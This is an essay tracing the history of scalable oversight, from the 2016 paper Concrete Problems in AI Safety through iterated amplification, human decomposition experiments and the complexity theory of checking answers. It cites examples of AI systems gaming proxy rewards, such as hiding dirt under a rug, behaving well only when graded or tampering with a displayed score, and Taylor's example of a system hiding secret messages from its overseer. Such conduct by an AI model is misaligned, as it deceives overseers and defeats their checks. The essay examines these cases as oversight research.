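Amodei and colleagues sorted the five problems by where the design of a system goes wrong. A designer trains a system to maximise an objective function, a formula that measures success. If the formula is wrong, the system may cause harmful side effects or exploit a loophole to earn a high score. If the formula is right, the system may still do damage while learning or in conditions unlike those in its training. Scalable oversight covers the case where the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but cannot practically do so often.

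The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the building about every object, but Amodei said in the interview that nobody would buy a robot that did. The robot has to ask a few times and work out the rest. He admitted that the robot was a parable and that he was fairly optimistic about solving that particular case. The difficulty he had in mind was that people's preferences depend on small details. For example, a concert ticket is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after.

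The section on scalable oversight defines the robot's objective more exactly as how happy the user would be "if the user spent a few hours looking at the result in detail". Nobody can spend a few hours on every training example, so designers use quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased when they walk in or whether any dirt is visible. The robot then learns to satisfy those signals. If it sweeps the dirt under a rug, it scores perfectly on visible dirt but would do badly on a detailed inspection.

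This definition assumes that the person would reach the right verdict given enough time. A homeowner who cannot follow a structural engineer's calculation would still be unable to judge it after a few hours. The 2016 definition therefore covers work that takes too long to judge but leaves out work that is too hard to judge. Christiano had written about the second problem a month earlier, calling it informed oversight. Other researchers later extended the term "scalable oversight" to cover both.

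### Two names for one problem

The authors used "scalable supervision" in the abstract and once in their overview, and "scalable oversight" everywhere else, including the section heading. They didn't explain why they used both, and may have changed the term late and missed two places. "Supervision" is the ordinary word in machine learning, where supervised learning means training on examples that people have labelled. "Oversight" is closer to the language of Christiano, who had been calling the person in charge an overseer since 2014.

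Neither phrase seems to have appeared before the paper, though Christiano had used both halves of the second one. In *Scalable AI control*, a post of his copied on Arbital, he wrote that he wanted to minimise the gap between how well AI systems can contribute to human values and how well they can pursue other values, though he thought no such gap existed yet. By "scalable" he apparently meant that a method should keep working as AI systems become more capable. In the 2016 paper the word has more to do with human attention, and a method scales if a little checking is enough for a lot of training. The Arbital copy has no date, but the paper's reference list dates Christiano's blog to 2015, so the post is probably earlier.

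The word "oversight" appears in the Arbital post *The steering problem*, also by Christiano, which Steinhardt had cited by June 2015. Christiano asked there how to turn human-level abilities into a program as useful as a well-motivated person, and he listed being able to "work without oversight" among such a person's merits. The 2016 paper instead used the word for something an AI system needs but can have only in small amounts.

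### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

The main proposal in the section is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. An agent learns by trial and error over many episodes, such as complete games or complete cleanings of an office, but sees its reward on only a small fraction of them. Its performance still counts every episode. If the episodes earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$ and the agent sees only those in a subset $S$, its score is

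$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i,$$

and not the average over $S$. An agent that cleaned properly only when someone was grading it would score badly.

In one version, the agent sees a random subset of the rewards. In the active version, which Amodei and colleagues found more interesting, the agent requests the rewards it expects to learn most from, and must keep both the number of requests and its total training time low.

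The obvious baseline is to discard the episodes without a visible reward and learn from the rest. Suppose an agent normally needs 500 graded episodes to learn a task. If it sees its reward on 10 percent of episodes, the baseline takes 5,000 episodes to collect 500 grades. An agent that made perfect use of the ungraded episodes would need only about 500 episodes in total, and a person would have to grade 50 of them.

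Ungraded episodes are useful because they still show the agent how the world behaves. Many reinforcement learning methods keep an estimate $V(s)$ of how much future reward to expect from a situation $s$, and revise it after each step with a rule of the form

$$V(s) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the situation that follows and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. An ungraded episode supplies $s$ and $s'$ but not $r$. The agent can fill in $r$ from a second model that learns to predict rewards from the graded episodes, or it can use the ungraded ones to improve its predictions of what follows what. The authors listed both options. The first closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback.

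The agent can also learn a series of substitutes for the real reward, each quicker to check than the last. The cleaning robot might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of the detailed inspection, and later that a check for visible dirt usually predicts that answer. Suppose there are 10,000 training episodes and an inspection takes three hours. Inspecting every episode would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of one person's working time. If a person inspects 50 episodes and answers a one-minute question after another 1,000, and the robot's camera covers the rest, the total is about 167 hours.

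The authors thought that this arrangement might also encourage honesty. A robot that rarely receives the real reward benefits from keeping its easily obtained signals accurate, because it uses them to find out how well it is doing. Hiding dirt under a rug makes the user's reaction useless as a guide to the real reward, so the robot should avoid it. This works only if the inspector looks under the rug. Otherwise the robot receives the full reward and has no reason to leave the mess in view. The authors did specify that the rare reward must be reliable, so their argument, like their definition, assumes that a careful person gets the answer right.

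"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments but reported no results from them. The simplest was to take a basic control task, such as moving a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, show the agent its reward on a random 10 percent of episodes, and see whether it learns nearly as quickly as it would with every reward. The authors expected this to work because the reward in such tasks is so simple. Atari games would come next. An agent might learn from a few questions, such as how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up, and read most of its progress from the score on the screen. To test safety, the experimenter could let the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one. The next step would be a task with a much more complex reward, such as robot walking or industrial control. People could give the rewards directly if the agent needed few enough of them.

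### Methods from machine learning

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists active reward learning among its approaches to the semi-supervised setting. This comes from active learning, an established field in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label, usually those that would teach it most. Daniel and colleagues had already applied this to rewards in a 2014 robotics paper. Their system treated people's direct feedback as the reward, learned to predict it, and decided when to ask for more.

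In distant supervision, people supply facts about the system's decisions as a whole, or rough hints about which ones are right, instead of grading individual decisions. In language processing, a researcher might tell a program that the average sentence contains at least one noun, or write a few rules that each produce many unreliable labels. For the cleaning robot, an equivalent might be the information that about one loose object in fifty is worth keeping. This would not identify those objects, but it would show that something was wrong if the robot was keeping half of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges that distant supervision is harder to apply to agents, because standard methods assume that examples are independent of one another, whereas an agent's decisions affect what it meets next.

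Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work among agents. The top agent makes a few broad decisions over long periods and hands each to a sub-agent, which it rewards for finishing the job. The sub-agents can delegate in turn, down to agents that take the basic actions. The person can give rewards rarely, because the top agent makes few decisions, while the agents below get frequent rewards from the one above them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called this approach particularly promising. It also noted in a footnote that a sub-agent might not serve the top agent's real goals, just as the top agent might not serve the person's, and suggested that research on one problem might help with the other.

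Of the three methods, hierarchical reinforcement learning looks most like the schemes in Christiano's posts, since HCH and ALBA also have someone who splits a task and passes the parts on. Amodei and colleagues traced the method to a 1993 paper by Dayan and Hinton, so machine learning researchers had worked with trees of delegating agents for more than twenty years before HCH. But hierarchical reinforcement learning uses the tree to spread a scarce reward among many learners and does not improve anyone's judgement, while the copies in ALBA are supposed to help the person judge better. Amodei and colleagues did not draw the comparison, although Christiano was one of them and had published ALBA four months earlier.

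### Footnotes, postings and thanks

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges in a footnote that its discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of its authors. The footnote does not name the author, but the essay was on the blog AI Control, which the reference list attributes to Christiano. The central method in the first academic discussion of scalable oversight therefore came from a blog post.

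This is the clearest evidence for the adoption account in the paper, but it covers only one part of the section. The section's other ten citations are all about machine learning or its applications to language and robots, and no step in the section relies on a theorem. In his essay, Christiano combined two standard parts of machine learning, learning from partly labelled data and learning from reward, and connected the combination to safety. The paper placed his idea beside established alternatives and proposed a series of experiments. Without the machine learning literature, the definition of the problem would be the same, but the list of methods would be much shorter.

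*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says in its review of related efforts that informal writing about safety by two of its co-authors, Christiano and Steinhardt, inspired parts of the paper. It cites Christiano's blog and Steinhardt's June 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. Steinhardt, then a doctoral student writing for other researchers, complained that machine learning had no good methods for making systems robust. He cited a program for recognising names in text that was 92 percent accurate on one dataset and 58 percent accurate on another that looked similar. This is very close to the problem the 2016 paper calls distributional shift.

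Steinhardt also wrote about why it is harder for an AI to learn values than facts. An AI with a false belief will eventually make a wrong prediction and can notice it, but an AI that has learned the wrong values may never get evidence of its mistake. People can't just label the right values, because they are often mistaken about what they value and their labels would contain systematic errors. He suggested studying methods that recover a hidden quantity from indirect evidence under well-understood assumptions. The paper's section on oversight also discussed weak supervision, which interested Steinhardt, but it assumed that the rare labels are correct. Because Steinhardt doubted the labels themselves, his essay is about a harder problem than the one the paper named, as are Christiano's posts on informed oversight.

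Steinhardt thanked Christiano, Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy and Nate Soares of MIRI, among others, for comments on a draft. A year later, Amodei and colleagues thanked twenty people for discussions and comments. Most were machine learning researchers, including Ian Goodfellow, Chelsea Finn and Geoffrey Irving, who would later be first author of the debate paper. They also thanked Karnofsky, Beckstead, Giving What We Can co-founder Toby Ord, Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and Daniel Dewey, who had given Christiano the name "reward engineering". They thanked another nine people for detailed feedback, including Shane Legg of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

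A Future of Life Institute grant, which the paper cites by number, supported Christiano. He did a smaller part of his work on the paper as a contractor, some of it at OpenAI. People near EA also read drafts or discussed the project. The acknowledgements don't credit anyone with the idea of scalable oversight, and the footnote is the only place where *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* traces part of that section to a particular text outside the academic literature.

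### The "futurist community" and what the paper left out

Amodei and colleagues distanced themselves somewhat from the people who had been writing about AI risk the longest. They called this cross-disciplinary group of academics and nonprofits, which included the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, the "Futurist Community". They credited MIRI with studying several of the problems in their own paper, but at a more philosophical level and with little application to modern machine learning. In the introduction, they argued that one can discuss accidents without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can make the discussion needlessly speculative. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), Google's announcement of the paper, described most earlier discussion of the risks as "very hypothetical and speculative".

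This was partly a difference of method. Amodei said in the interview that the scenarios Bostrom described were what the paper's problems would look like in a system more powerful than people. He called his disagreement with the AI safety community tactical, because he wanted problems that researchers could test repeatedly and learn from. He also thought this approach had won over sceptics such as Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had spoken out against worries about long-term risk. Amodei believed they had objected largely because they found the problem too vague to work on.

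"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contains little of Christiano's thinking, probably because the aim was to find problems that were "ready for experimentation today." It mentions neither HCH nor amplification, though he had published on both by February. Nobody could then have run an experiment on a team of copies writing a physics textbook, but a student could hide 90 percent of the rewards in a simple control task. The paper also leaves out complexity theory and does not present oversight as a contest between a powerful prover and a limited verifier.

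"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came closest to that idea in its section on reward hacking. The reward is normally a fixed formula that the system can probe for weaknesses, so the paper suggested replacing it with a second agent to look for situations that the system rates highly and a person would rate poorly. It compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. It added that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in a subtle sense, than the one it checks. A person supervising a stronger AI doesn't meet that condition.

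MIRI took up the harder half of oversight in the same year. Its agenda on advanced machine learning systems, Taylor et al. (2016), listed informed oversight as one of eight research topics. Jessica Taylor presented the agenda at EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference, and credited the problem to Christiano in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Her example was a system that writes stories for a person to score. Besides plagiarising, it might hide a secret message in the text. She pointed out that the time needed to hide a message might grow only polynomially, which computers can usually manage, while the time needed to detect it might grow exponentially, which soon becomes impractical.

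At an EA conference, Taylor gave an argument from complexity theory for why an overseer might fail, though she made it in passing and proved nothing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, uses no such argument in its section on oversight, so the theory did not enter through the academic paper.

The two groups were on good terms. In its newsletter, MIRI called the Google-led paper a "very promising new AI safety research agenda", and Taylor described it as a more empirical companion to MIRI's work. She hoped that relatively independent approaches would reach similar conclusions. The paper's acknowledgments include Taylor, and both agendas drew on Christiano, so the approaches were less independent than she suggested.

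Amodei moved to OpenAI within weeks of the paper's publication, and said in August that he and his colleagues would follow it with papers on "actual real systems". A year later, according to the notes in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he still thought that the most valuable safety research also helps with present-day problems, and that people can do it like any other machine learning research.

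## The 2018 OpenAI paper on iterated amplification

In October 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published the paper *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They turned the amplification loop from Christiano's 2016 blog posts into a training procedure for a neural network and tried it on five small algorithmic problems. Christiano wrote the posts and led the paper, so comparing the two is the most direct test of the adoption account.

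### How the training works

The paper is about tasks where neither a program nor a person can readily judge how well a neural network is doing. When an agent sets economic policy or manages the security of a large computer network, for example, one person cannot take in enough of the situation to judge its actions. The outcomes would eventually show how well the agent did, but far too slowly for training.

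The method uses a person, $H$, and a network in training, $X$. $H$ answers a question by asking copies of $X$ simpler questions and combining their answers. The paper calls this team $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, and $X$ learns to give the team's answers by itself. Christiano called the same team $A^+$ in 2016, when he described it as a person building on a policy $A$.

If $H$ had to lead the team for every training example, the method would take at least as much labour as labelling the examples by hand. The authors therefore train another network, $H'$, to imitate $H$. Four processes run in parallel:

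1. $H$ answers a sample of questions with help from $X$. For each one, $H$ asks a fixed number of subquestions, reads the replies and gives a final answer, and the program stores the whole exchange.
2. $H'$ learns from these exchanges to predict what $H$ will ask and what $H$ will conclude.
3. $H'$ takes over the role of $H$ on a much larger number of questions, and the program stores each question with its final answer.
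4. $X$ learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to give those final answers directly.

At first $X$ answers at random, so the team can correctly answer only the questions $H$ could have answered alone. From there the loop works as it did for adding eight numbers, with $X$ always slightly less capable than the team.

$H$ never sees all the material a question is about. In the experiments, $H$ can look up single facts, such as whether two points on a map are connected, and always gets the correct answer. A person could in principle supervise work on a hundred-page design document this way without reading it. Training is also about ten times faster, because $X$ processes the material once and then answers many questions about it.

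### The five tasks

In each task, $X$ receives a block of data and answers questions about it. The difficulty grows from 8 items to 64 during training, but only when $X$ can predict at least 85 percent of the team's answers.

| Task | Question | How $H$ splits it | Calls to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after $k$ rounds of the same shuffle? | Do half the rounds, then the other half | 7,000 |
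| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier ones? | Find the two earlier values, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
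| Wildcard search | What do the values add up to over all binary strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Suppose $H$ wants to know where a card ends up after 13 rounds of a fixed shuffle. $H$ asks $X$ where the card is after six rounds, asks where a card at that position will be after another six, and looks up the last round directly. $X$ learned to answer six-round questions from a team that combined two three-round answers. Without a trained network, splitting a question about 63 rounds all the way down takes 63 look-ups, as many as following the card round by round. As with long sums, distillation is what reduces the work.

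The shortest-path procedure is more like trial and improvement than splitting a job into parts. To find the first step of a route, $H$ asks $X$ the same question it is trying to answer. $H$ then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point, and checks that both are neighbours of that point. If they are, $H$ asks $X$ how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one. $X$'s early distances are mostly wrong, but $H$ can check directly whether two points are adjacent, so reliable answers spread outward from there. The team improves because it can compare two guesses.

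"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" compares amplification with supervised learning from correct answers, which can be computed because the tasks are artificial. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown relative to supervised learning. The goal was only to match supervised learning, since amplification had no access to the correct answers.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to $H$, hundreds or thousands of times fewer. Amplification reduced only $H$'s labour. $X$ still trained on a comparable number of examples, which $H'$ and $X$ produced.

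Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question. Producing one answer requires 3 to 10 calls to $X$ and $H'$, and $X$ then trains on that answer about ten times, so producing the data takes about as long as learning from it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei expected the labour saving to carry over to realistic tasks, because splitting a question is easier than solving it without help. They also expected realistic tasks to need far more examples of splitting, since imitating a person might take a high-quality language model.

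### A program in place of the person

In the experiments, a short program written for each task played the part of $H$ instead of a person. The paper states that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". OpenAI's announcement of 22 October, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), describes the method as if people gave the demonstrations, and only later explains that using an actual human "introduces complications, so we haven't done this yet".

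The program also made the tasks easier in a way that the labour figures don't reflect. $H$'s rules for combining answers were correct, and every fact $H$ looked up was true, so a wrong answer could come only from imperfect learning. A person comparing two designs for a transit system, the paper's example of a realistic task, has to weigh cost against convenience and guess how many people will ride. If the person weighs them badly, $X$ will learn to do the same, and there is no correct answer to check its answer against.

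"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" argues that people could play $H$'s part because a team of copies has an easier job than a human organisation. The team can be very inefficient, since a model can still learn from ten copies that do only 10 percent better than one. The copies can also work one after another, and nobody has to manage office politics. Human organisations face all these difficulties and still often outperform individuals.

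This supports the claim that a team can beat one copy in a given round. The method needs that to hold in every round, and Christiano's 2016 example of the relativity textbook had put this in doubt. The paper mentions neither that example nor his formal notion of an obstruction, so the blog posts covered the method's limits more fully.

### Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero

Christiano and colleagues presented their method as a relative of Expert Iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). In Expert Iteration, a slow search procedure (the expert) improves on the output of a fast neural network (the apprentice), and the network then learns to imitate the search.

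Anthony and his co-authors, all at University College London, tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of stones. The network plays against itself to generate positions. In each position the search simulates thousands of continuations and recommends a move, and the network learns to predict these recommendations. The improved network then directs the next search towards promising moves. With a trained network added, their basic search won 97 percent of games against the same search without one, whereas with twice as many simulations it won only 56 percent. Their final program won 75.3 percent of games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when each ran 10,000 simulations per move.

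DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used the same loop to learn Go without any human games, and Anthony and colleagues estimated that its training took about 100,000 times as much computation as theirs. They called DeepMind's work an independent discovery. DeepMind had submitted its paper before they published the first version of theirs in May 2017, and *Nature* published DeepMind's paper that October.

The method translates easily into amplification, with the network corresponding to $X$ and the search to $H$ working with copies of $X$. In a game, however, the search uses rules that determine who won. Christiano and colleagues claimed as their contribution that a similar process can work without an outside objective, when the goal exists only in how $H$ splits questions and combines the answers.

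Christiano wrote about amplification before Expert Iteration appeared in 2017, though the paper alone would give the impression that amplification is a variation on that method. He published ALBA in February 2016 and the post on capability amplification that October. In January 2017, four months before Expert Iteration appeared, he gave a talk whose slides described "bootstrapping reward functions" for reinforcement learning and pointed to code for ALBA (Christiano 2017). So he could not have taken the loop from the published work on Expert Iteration. Nothing suggests that the London group took it from him either. They motivated their method with psychological research on intuition and deliberation and existing work on imitation learning, and they cited nothing on AI safety.

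Iterated amplification and Expert Iteration were most likely developed independently from the same older technique. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies Expert Iteration as a version of approximate policy iteration, which alternates between improving a strategy and training a model to reproduce the improved one. Anyone with a background in reinforcement learning would know this pattern. Christiano used its vocabulary in his post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (19 October 2017), where he described AlphaGo Zero's search as a "policy-improvement-operator" and called the program a nice proof of concept for his strategy. He also wrote that the network "chases this moving target", and the 2018 paper uses nearly the same words about $X$.

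AlphaGo Zero did influence the experiments. When the post reappeared on LessWrong in 2019, Charlie Steiner commented, much as Yudkowsky had the year before, that amplification lacks the signal that a winner provides in Go. Christiano, commenting as paulfchristiano (2019), agreed that AlphaGo Zero was in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments. So although the loop did not come from academic machine learning, the field helped prompt the question that the paper tested, which was whether the loop stays stable without a signal like the winner of a game.

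### What the comparison with Go hides

In July 2018, three months before the paper, AlexMennen (2018) wrote in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people had "often" compared amplification to AlphaGo Zero. He objected that people judge a Go program only by how well it plays, and so don't distinguish its abilities from its goals. Amplification is supposed to improve a system's abilities without spoiling its goals.

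The five toy tasks share a weakness as tests. $X$'s answer, such as a distance, is either right or wrong, and no experiment measured whether $X$ had learned anything its trainers would not want. Ofer, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Christiano's post, thought the hardest part of the scheme was making distillation safe, since ordinary supervised learning gives no assurance about what a network does in cases it was not trained on. He noted that the paper did not focus on this.

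Ofer also doubted that a safe version could compete with unrestricted systems. He estimated a 5 percent chance that OpenAI could use this method to build an aligned system in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take, and a 60 percent chance that it could do so in at most a hundred times as long. His estimates assumed a narrow version of the scheme that distils only by supervised learning. Christiano had been much more hopeful in 2017, when he gave the basic strategy perhaps as high as a 50 percent chance of eventually training benign, state-of-the-art agents. The paper's finding that computation doubled does not settle the disagreement, because its experiments placed no safety restrictions on how $X$ learned.

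### The reference list and older relatives

The paper has about two dozen references and no acknowledgements. It cites none of Christiano's posts on amplification, although the 2016 paper had cited his blog. It does cite a post on OpenAI's own blog, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, so the omission was not due to a rule against citing blogs. It also cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for concerns about powerful AI systems whose goals do not match people's preferences.

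The omission is poor evidence about where the idea came from, because Christiano had no need to credit himself and machine learning authors often leave out their own informal writing. But it affected how later researchers credited the idea, since anyone who followed the citations would date amplification to 2018 and place it after Expert Iteration.

Christiano and colleagues compared their method with dynamic programming, in which a program solves small problems first, stores the answers in a table and uses them to solve larger ones. In amplification, the table is replaced by a neural network, $X$, which may also answer questions that nobody has asked before, correctly or not. They also distinguished their method from earlier networks with a recursive structure, which split a problem each time they solve one. $X$ uses splitting only during training and may end up solving the problem in a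 completely different way. They did not mention any complexity class, though the debate paper had connected this kind of recursion with PSPACE five months earlier.

Outside machine learning, iterated amplification most closely resembles crowdsourcing, in which an organiser splits a large job into small tasks for many online workers and assembles the results. Workers who each spend a few minutes on a task are much like Christiano's team of short-lived copies, and in both cases it is uncertain whether the pieces will fit together. The 2018 paper cites no work on crowdsourcing, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

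### Tests with people

Ought, a nonprofit whose board included Christiano, took up the question the 2018 experiments had left open. In *Ought*, Pace describes the nonprofit's focus as factored cognition, or solving a problem by splitting it among people who each see only a small part. The LessWrong page *Ought* dates Andreas Stuhlmüller's post *Factored Cognition* to 5 December 2018, six weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

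In one set of experiments, Ought had people evaluate arguments piece by piece. They could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones by finding an implausible step in the argument for a false claim. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. If people judge each step correctly 80 percent of the time, and independently, they judge all five correctly only about a third of the time. Ought thought larger trees of questions, better guidelines and evidence other than direct quotations would help.

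OpenAI's alignment team, which Christiano managed with Jan Leike, tried decomposition on a much larger task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut each book into passages, the model summarised the passages, and then it summarised the summaries until only one was left. If each round shortened the text tenfold, a novel of 100,000 words would shrink to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100. At every stage, people wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two, but they judged each summary only against the text it summarised. Having people read the whole book would have made each piece of training data more than fifty times as expensive.

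Wu and colleagues described this as a form of iterated amplification and credited the 2018 paper as a direct inspiration. They traced task decomposition to papers by Singh in 1992 and by Dayan and Hinton in 1993. Unlike the 2018 method, theirs used a fixed program to do all the splitting, so the work tested how well people could judge combined answers but not how well they could break down tasks. They also departed from the 2018 method by skipping distillation into a single model that could go straight from book to summary, because that model would have needed to read far more text at once than theirs could.

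They paid people to read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rate summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 percent scored 5, as did some human summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than human ones, and they often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single step because errors from every level added up. Training on the whole tree of tasks worked no better than training on its first branch.

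Other errors came from splitting the text. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. Mystery novels are harder still, because a detail that looks trivial in an early chapter may explain the crime much later.

Wu and colleagues thought that learning how to split a text, instead of using a fixed rule, might fix some of these mistakes. They doubted it would fix all of them, and wrote that task decomposition "could be fundamentally limiting". Their example was a novel in which love or resentment builds through small details in many chapters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the summary of the whole book. Wei Dai had raised nearly the same objection about translation.

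## What complexity theory knew about checking answers before 2018

The judges of the book summaries had too little time to check an answer against everything it depended on. Complexity theorists had worked on an abstract version of this problem since the 1970s. By 2018 they knew that a weak checker can use far stronger helpers it does not trust, if the exchange follows the right rules. They had found two kinds of rules through separate lines of research.

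### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose a machine has 60 switches and a list of rules such as "switch 3 is on or switch 17 is off", and someone wants a setting that satisfies every rule. There are $2^{60}$ settings, about $10^{18}$, so a computer trying a billion a second could take 36 years to find one. Better methods are much faster on most lists, but every known method takes exponential time on the hardest ones. Checking a proposed setting takes a single pass down the list.

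Theorists call an amount of work polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof, called a witness, that a computer can check in polynomial time. The switch problem is in NP because a working setting is a witness. Nearly all theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

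A "no" is harder to support. If no setting satisfies the rules, there is no obvious short document that would prove this to a sceptic, who might have to check every setting.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The switch problem is also in PSPACE, because a computer can try every setting using a 60-bit counter and erase its work after each one. Christiano's HCH tree of 111,111 people can be worked through with little memory in the same way. A clerk who handled one person at a time would need notes on at most six people at once, those on the path from the top of the tree to the current question.

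Many two-player games are also in PSPACE. *Computational Complexity* (2022), a set of University of Oxford lecture slides, uses the game Geography, in which players take turns pushing a token along one-way links in a network. They may use each link only once, and a player who cannot move loses. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there. A witness that the first player can force a win would have to include a reply to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent has two choices on each of 30 turns, that is about a billion lines of play.

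### Alternation

In *Alternation*, a 1981 article based on two conference papers from 1976, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer generalized the connection between games and memory. They defined a machine whose computation works like a game. At some steps a player who wants the machine to accept chooses what happens next, and at other steps an opponent who wants it to reject chooses. The machine accepts an input if the first player has a winning strategy. They proved that such machines, running in polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

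One direction of the proof is simple. A computer can find out who wins a game of polynomial length by exploring one line of play at a time, storing only the current line and a few notes on each position in it.

For the other direction, take a program that uses 1,000 bits of memory and runs for $2^{20}$ steps, about a million. The first player, Ann, claims it ends with "yes". She writes down what the memory contained halfway through, and her opponent, Ben, chooses which half of the run to dispute. Ann then writes down the memory at the midpoint of that half, and Ben chooses again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about one step, and a checker can run that step to see who is right.

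If Ann's original claim is false, then her claim about at least one of the two halves of the run is also false, whatever midpoint she gives. Ben can keep picking a false half until only a single step is left. If her claim is true, she writes down the real contents each time and Ben has no false half to pick. The players exchange about 20,000 bits, and the checker never runs the program. In general, a program with $s$ bits of memory has about $2^s$ possible states, so about $s$ rounds of $s$ bits are enough.

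The checker needs no random choices, but the theorem assumes that both players play perfectly. If Ben overlooks the bad half once, Ann can win with a false claim.

Chandra and colleagues wanted to generalise nondeterminism, the idea behind NP, and to learn how time and memory relate. Their players are a way of describing a computation, and neither has to persuade anyone. Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer had already been studying shorter games of this kind, prompted by the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is as short as possible. Games with a fixed number of turns define the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies between NP and PSPACE.

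### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. They were cryptographers who wanted to measure how much knowledge a proof gives away beyond the truth of its claim. László Babai proposed a similar system the same year to classify problems in group theory. Both systems have a powerful prover that may lie and a limited verifier that can ask questions and make random choices.

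A wine tasting shows why random choices help. Suppose a friend claims to tell apart two wines that taste the same to you. You secretly toss a coin to decide which one to pour, then ask your friend which it is. A friend who can taste the difference is right every time, while one who is bluffing gets through 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, you can be confident that the wines differ, even though you still can't taste the difference yourself.

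Theorists require that in such a test an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and that any prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. In Babai's version the prover sees the coin tosses, which would ruin the wine test. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that any problem with an interactive proof that uses secret coins also has one that uses public coins.

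For several years nobody knew how much interactive proofs could do. Then Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check enormous sums. Adi Shamir extended it to prove that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in PSPACE with the help of one untrusted prover, a result written IP = PSPACE. Alternation reaches the same class, but an interactive proof has no second prover to point out the first one's lies.

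### The sum-check protocol

Lund and his colleagues' method, the sum-check protocol, works on a small example. Let

$$g(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y + 3xy.$$

The prover claims to know the sum of $g$ over all inputs where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 2, 3 and 7, so the true sum is 13. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts, and 38 becomes 4. The modulus has to be larger than any total the prover might claim, because otherwise a claim of 30 would pass as 13.

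The verifier first asks for the sum over $y$ alone, as a formula in $X$. The honest answer is

$$g(X,0) + g(X,1) = (1 + 2X) + (2 + 5X) = 7X + 3.$$

The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, 3 + 10 = 13. A prover who claims 14 cannot send $7X + 3$, because it would fail this check, so it has to send some other line, such as $8X + 3$. The verifier now draws a random number from 0 to 16 for $X$ and asks about the sum at that point. Here is what happens if it draws 5 for $X$ and later 3 for $Y$:

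| Step | Honest prover, claims 13 | Lying prover, claims 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in $X$ | $7X + 3$ | $8X + 3$ |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 + 11 = 14 |
| Value at $X = 5$ | 38, which is 4 | 43, which is 9 |
| Formula for $g(5,Y)$ | $16Y + 11$ | $4Y + 11$ |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 11 + 10 = 21, which is 4 | 11 + 15 = 26, which is 9 |
| Value at $Y = 3$ | 59, which is 8 | 23, which is 6 |
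| Verifier's own $g(5,3)$ | 8, so it accepts | 8, so it rejects |

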